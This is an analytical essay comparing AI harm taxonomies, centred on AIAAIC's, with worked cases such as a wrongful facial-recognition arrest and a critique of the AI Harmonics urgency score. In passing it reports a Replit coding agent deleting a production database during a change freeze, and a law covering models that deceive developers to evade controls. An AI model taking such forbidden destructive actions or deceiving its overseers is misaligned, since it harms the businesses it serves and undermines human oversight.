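These differences would change how the case of Angela Lipps is recorded. Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent five months in jail after a false facial recognition match. CSET's framework, unlike AIAAIC's taxonomy, requires annotators to first check that the harm would not have happened if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently. The system need not be the only cause. Lipps's detention in North Dakota easily passes this test, but her time in the Tennessee jail is harder to classify because it also involved alleged probation violations.

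CSET's version for the AI Incident Database would also record that a human was "in the loop", since the software only produced a lead and the police had to act on it. But that version covers just three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It would include her loss of liberty but not her trauma, isolation or damaged reputation, which are all in AIAAIC's taxonomy.

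Shelby and colleagues name wrongful arrest as a harm to the legal system and put it under their societal theme, whereas AIAAIC treats it as one person's loss of liberty. Their quality-of-service theme would also prompt an analyst to check whether the software makes more mistakes with people of Lipps's age, sex or race. An AIAAIC annotator would record discrimination only if the sources reported it or suggested that it was likely. Unlike Shelby and colleagues' themes, AIAAIC separates the loss of liberty from the loss of due process and labels each as actual or potential.

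Under the MIT repository's categories, the cause would probably be "other", unintentional and after deployment, because the software made the false match and a detective then asked for a warrant. The obvious subdomain is "overreliance and unsafe use", which AIAAIC's rule about causes excludes from her record. But the MIT entry would not include her statement that she lost her home and car.

The tracker would add a severity rating, which could separate five months in jail from one night, though it might not separate them by much. In a survey of experts, MIT defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If the tracker's scale has a similar top, one person's five months in jail would rank near the bottom. The lowest level, Negligible, also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

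### Do incompatible schemes matter?

Two schemes may include the same harm but categorize it differently. AIAAIC's taxonomy places privacy loss under Human Rights and Civil Liberties. Shelby and colleagues classify it as an interpersonal harm, CSET's framework separates it from violations of human and civil rights, and the MIT repository groups it with security. A chart of human rights harms could therefore include thousands of privacy cases or none, depending on the scheme used.

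Abercrombie and colleagues object that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database produce inconsistent results because their definitions of harm differ. They describe their own taxonomy as interoperable, but their paper has no category-by-category mapping to another scheme, and the table of ticks is the closest thing to one.

Sidhu and colleagues, who reviewed the field in 2026, think conflicting definitions are a bigger problem than competing taxonomies. A legal definition of an incident determines what a company has to report. The European Union's AI Act limits "serious incidents" to harm that has happened, while a California law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. The reviewers argue that taxonomies can coexist because some explain why an incident happened and others describe the harm it caused. The AI Incident Database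 hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, though nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

Explaining an incident is different from describing its harm, which is a good reason to have one taxonomy of causes and another of harms. This is a weaker reason to have both the AIAAIC and CSET taxonomies, because both classify harms. The two can still serve different audiences, but they divide harms differently, so their counts will not be comparable.

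Sidhu and colleagues quote AIAAIC's definition of an incident and mention its repository. Their survey of taxonomies covers CSET's, MIT's and one on the technical causes of failure, but not AIAAIC's harms taxonomy, which had been published two years earlier.

A shared taxonomy would not by itself make incident counts meaningful. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, which uses data from the OECD and the AI Incident Database but not from AIAAIC, explains that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the technology, and how often each use does harm.

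Its main example is chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts or fail to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two for 2024 to twelve for 2025. Using OpenAI's figures and other partial sources, the paper roughly estimates that conversations in the United States in which people sought help with such thoughts rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about a third, even as the number of harmful conversations grew. Likewise, a rise in AIAAIC's "self-harm" entries would not show whether chatbots had become more dangerous or just more popular.

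### Harm or risk?

The choice between classifying harms and risks also reflects a dispute about priorities. Pownall and Kanayama argue that talk of speculative risks distracts from harm people are suffering now. They blame the media and some researchers as well as companies. Stories about superintelligence wiping out humanity get the media more attention than stories about a biased hiring tool, and some researchers prefer risks that suit mathematical fields such as game theory. They do not oppose research on existential risk, but they don't want it to overshadow urgent problems.

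*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* rightly says that people confuse harms with risks. It points out that Critch and Russell's paper lists security breaches as a harm alongside monetary loss, though a breach may hurt nobody. The MIT repository is another example. Slattery and colleagues say that its domains capture "consequent harms", but the domains include weapons development and loss of control, which can be extremely dangerous before they injure anyone. AIAAIC's own list also counts some risks as harms, such as over-reliance.

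Pownall and Kanayama's claim that attention has moved from present harms to future ones is plausible but untested. Confused terms do not show such a shift, and they offer no figures on news coverage, research funding or legislation.

They also object to page 183 of *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which, they say, calls AIAAIC's taxonomy one of hazards. The label is wrong, but Abercrombie and colleagues themselves recommend the taxonomy for risk management, including the fundamental rights assessments that the EU's AI Act requires. They argue that a risk model needs both the likelihood of an incident and the expected harm, and that their list helps with the second. A risk assessor who follows this advice will use the nine types as a checklist of things that could go wrong.

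The argument for classifying harms that have not yet happened is that a record of past harms can't include the first disaster of its kind. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) indicates what such a record could miss. It reports a survey of 272 experts on the repository's 24 risk areas. For 18 of these areas, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% if companies and governments carried on as they were. Even with cost-effective precautions, the average estimate was above 5% for all 24.

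These percentages are averages of expert opinion. The definition of catastrophe includes a purely financial loss of $100 billion, and the figures can't be added because the risk areas overlap. But the experts could be far too pessimistic and still be right that some of these risks need attention. Even a 1% chance of a million deaths would justify preparation, which requires naming the risk first.

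AIAAIC's taxonomy lets annotators label a harm as potential, but only if they can tie it to a reported incident. CSET's "harm issues" also include faults that engineers find in testing, such as the trouble self-driving cars have seeing lanes and obstacles in snow.

Of the five risks that MIT's experts thought would do the most severe harm, three have rough equivalents among AIAAIC's 69 specific harms: false information, the centralisation of power, and weapons and cyberattacks. The other two, dangerous capabilities in AI systems and competition that pushes developers to neglect safety, have no entry because they are sources of harm rather than harms themselves. Leaving them out is consistent with AIAAIC's rules, but a government relying on harm records alone would learn about these two risks only through the damage they caused.

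## What has it been used for, and what did that show?

Abercrombie and colleagues meant the taxonomy to have uses beyond citizens' complaints, journalism and campaigning. Teachers could use it to explain what goes wrong, governments could base complaint forms on its categories, and regulators could use the resulting data to set priorities. Companies could work through the categories when managing risks or carrying out the fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU AI Act. The researchers thought this would help small firms most, because compliance is expensive.

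The taxonomy's developers had some evidence of demand, but it came from the AIAAIC repository, which teachers, professional associations and businesses already used for training. They cite a 2023 article by Hilary Bussell and Amanda Larson on an international studies course, but it predates the taxonomy, so it shows interest in the repository's cases rather than the taxonomy's categories. The best-documented uses of the taxonomy itself are in research, though even there people often use AIAAIC's incidents without its categories.

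Abercrombie and colleagues warned that classifying harms might not reduce any of them. They suggest that the categories may not match how engineers design systems, which would make them of little use to developers, or how campaign groups press for change. For example, an engineer can't learn from an entry for Angela Lipps's lost liberty why the software matched her face to a stranger's, nor can a campaigner learn which police rule would have kept her out of jail.

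### AI Harmonics

The main published application is *AI Harmonics*, in which Sofia Vei, Paolo Giudici and three co-authors rank types of harm by how urgently they need attention. Vei and Giudici also co-wrote the taxonomy, and its acknowledgements thank two of the other three, so this was not an independent test.

The data are the 816 annotations from March and April 2024. Each annotation also records which of nine groups suffered the harm: artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government or the general public. "Subjects" are people targeted by a system they have little control over, such as patients, students or immigrants.

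The dates fall within the working group's own test rounds, so the annotations probably cover no more than the 39 incidents in those rounds. Vei and colleagues sometimes call the annotations incidents, which makes the evidence look much broader than it is. Their chart shows 40 "incidents" in which vulnerable groups suffered human rights harms, probably more than the number of real events in the whole dataset.

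Because the annotations use an early version of the categories, the study gives psychological harm two scores and environmental harm none.

### How the score works

The score, called AIH, is supposed to show how heavily a type of harm falls on the groups for which harm is most severe. Someone first ranks the groups from least to most severe. For each type of harm, the method then works out what share of the annotations belongs to each group, multiplies the share by a weight, and adds up the results:

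AIH = sum of [share of group j × (2j − 1) ÷ 2M]

Here M is the number of groups and j is a group's rank. The weights are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. With three groups they are 1/6, 3/6 and 5/6.

| Rank | Weight | Share of annotations | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least severe) | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.3 | 0.150 |
| 3 (most severe) | 0.833 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.40 |

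Reversing the ranking gives the group with half the annotations the largest weight and raises the score to 0.60, although the harm is the same.

AIH is an average rank, though Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of concentration. They adapted it from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. A harm spread evenly over nine groups scores 0.5, and so does a harm that falls entirely on the fifth group. A harm that falls only on the lowest-ranked group gets the minimum score, 0.06, even though it is completely concentrated.

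They also compare AIH with the Criticality Index, a measure from cyber risk research, and treat the close match as support for their method. But they show in the same paper that each measure is a linear function of the other, so the two would agree on any data and the comparison can't validate either.

### What the results depend on

Political and Economic harms ranked as the most urgent and Financial and Business harms as the least. Vei and colleagues also calculated the lowest and highest scores each type could get under any ranking of the groups.

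| Harm type in the data | AIH | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political & economic | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Emotional & psychological | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Societal & cultural | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Human rights & civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
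| Financial & business | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The ranking behind the main scores puts artists lowest, followed by subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups and government, with the general public at the top. Vei and colleagues call this ranking illustrative and say that users of the method can replace it, but it largely determines the result. Political harms score 0.85, almost the highest that any ranking could produce, because they fall mostly on the public and government, the two highest-ranked groups.

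Physical harms have the same possible range. Most annotations of physical harm concern vulnerable groups and users, so anyone who ranked these two groups highest could easily find physical harm the most urgent type.

The ranking also bases severity on the victim's group, regardless of what happened to the victim. The death of a self-driving car's passenger, who is a user, would add less to the Physical score than a bruise to a passer-by, who belongs to the general public. The groups overlap too. Lipps fits the definition of a subject, which would give each of her harms a weight of 0.17. But the definition of vulnerable groups includes women, and an annotator who put her there would raise that weight to 0.72.

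Vei and colleagues tested how stable their results were by swapping randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups in the ranking once, twice or five times. The order of the harm types hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.97 or more, so small disagreements about the ranking matter little. But moving the general public from the top to the bottom would take eight such swaps, and reversing the whole ranking would take 36. People who disagree about whose suffering matters most may well have rankings that differ by that much.

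They also deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the types with the highest and lowest scores stayed the same. This test is weaker than it sounds because several volunteers annotated each incident, so random deletion would leave most incidents in the data. Deleting whole incidents would have shown whether the scores depended on a few of them.

The highest possible scores are more informative than the AIH scores because they rise as harm becomes concentrated in fewer groups, regardless of how anyone ranks those groups. On this measure, political and physical harms tie as the most concentrated, which supports part of the study's conclusion. Financial harms are the most evenly spread. Autonomy harms, which the study describes as fairly uniform, are about as concentrated as psychological ones. They fall mainly on users and artists, and their AIH score is low partly because artists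 are at the bottom of the ranking.

The study shows that AIAAIC's annotations can support new analysis, especially because they record who was harmed. But its claim that policymakers can "confidently prioritize" the same types of harm is too strong. The sample is a few dozen incidents that the working group chose for testing, and the order of priority comes largely from a ranking that nobody has defended.

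### A starting point for another list

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon made the clearest outside use of the taxonomy by merging it with a list of generative AI risks by Laura Weidinger and others. The result had 41 harms in 12 categories.

They had to add only one harm that they had not found in earlier work, "overburdening ecosystems". Their example is magazines that closed their online submission portals because they received so many poor AI-generated submissions. This suggests that the AIAAIC list is broad, though some of the coverage came from Weidinger's list, and the incidents involved only generative AI.

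The structure needed more work than the content. Both earlier lists treated privacy violations as a single harm, so Li and colleagues created a category for privacy and security and filled it with harms from a third taxonomy. AIAAIC's one entry, "privacy loss", would have covered both a chatbot that leaks conversations and a company that scrapes photos.

Their findings also show why it helps to record the victim as well as the harm. Most incidents hurt people who had not used the system. In all but one case, autonomy harms such as impersonation fell on someone other than the user. In the *AI Harmonics* data, by contrast, users are one of the two groups with the most annotations. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies cover different technologies and define their groups differently, but neither describes AI harm in general.

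### Research that takes the incidents and leaves the categories

Other researchers have used AIAAIC mainly as a source of cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository held 2,249 records on 17 June 2026. The paper draws on it and the AI Incident Database for 695 incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Wang, Zhu and colleagues wrote their own list of 12 failure modes because they wanted to classify the breakdown that led to the harm, whereas AIAAIC's taxonomy classifies the harm itself.

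In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, from 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a business's production database during a freeze on changes. AIAAIC's taxonomy can be used to classify the loss, but Wang and colleagues wanted to know what the business's founder could have seen, stopped or undone.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) also needed information that the taxonomy leaves out. For 202 privacy and ethical incidents from AIAAIC, it classifies the causes, the parties responsible, who disclosed the incident and what followed. It arranges 13 types of incident by stage in a system's life, from the collection of training data to the wording of user agreements.

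The researchers criticise the repository's classification and inconsistent terms. They seem to mean the existing labels on its entries, which Abercrombie and colleagues had also found limiting, rather than the nine harm types. In a small check that supports the criticism, 12 of 20 reports without a "privacy" or "ethics" label met the study's definition of a privacy or ethical incident.

Both studies used new categories, but this is weak evidence about the quality of AIAAIC's taxonomy, since a list of harms was never meant to explain causes or assign responsibility. A new taxonomy is also easier to present as an original contribution than the careful use of an existing one.

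Researchers' choice of another taxonomy is more significant when they want to classify harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 incidents from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For half of the 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after, the company never disclosed that type of risk. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to the information people rely on.

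To compare warnings with events, Allmendinger and colleagues needed one set of categories for both. They used the 24 risk types in MIT's AI Risk Repository, which other researchers had already applied to the AI Incident Database. They wanted categories narrow enough to separate a chatbot's mistakes from wider damage to public information, but broad enough that a company could have named the risk in advance. AIAAIC's taxonomy has nine broad types and 69 narrow harms, with no level in between. MIT's list was a sensible choice for this purpose, and the choice shows that even researchers studying AIAAIC's own incidents may use another taxonomy.

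*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving minors, 141 of them from AIAAIC and most of the rest from the OECD. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447, about a third. AIAAIC's taxonomy has no entry for child sexual abuse, so using it would have hidden the study's largest finding under general headings such as harassment.

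Jiao and colleagues name other taxonomies as their sources, but their list includes the AIAAIC labels "cultural dispossession" and "historical revisionism", as well as "overburdening ecosystems", the harm that Li and colleagues added. AIAAIC's wording probably reached their study through Li and colleagues' study. If so, counting only direct uses of the AIAAIC taxonomy understates its influence.

Two members of the team independently coded a sample of 150 incidents and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for harm categories, which is enough for tentative conclusions. This figure does not directly measure agreement under AIAAIC's taxonomy. The coders gave each incident one harm to individuals and one to the wider population, from eleven categories at each level. AIAAIC's annotators can record any number of harms from a list of 69, so they have far more ways to disagree.

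The main problem with these separate lists is that their results can't be added together. For example, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm to the student as a loss of autonomy, but it would fall under Human Rights and Civil Liberties in AIAAIC's taxonomy. When researchers make a new list instead of using AIAAIC's, they also miss a chance to find out how well outsiders can apply it.

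*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) bears most directly on the warning that classification may change nothing, because it examines how people responded to harm. The researchers noticed that many incidents in the repository ended in general statements or vague promises to investigate, while others led to audits, product recalls or compensation. They identified 671 relevant incidents and used 200 of them to sort responses by four goals: acknowledgement, attribution, remedy and reform. AIAAIC's taxonomy covers none of these, so it can record that Lipps lost her car and other property but not whether anyone compensated her.
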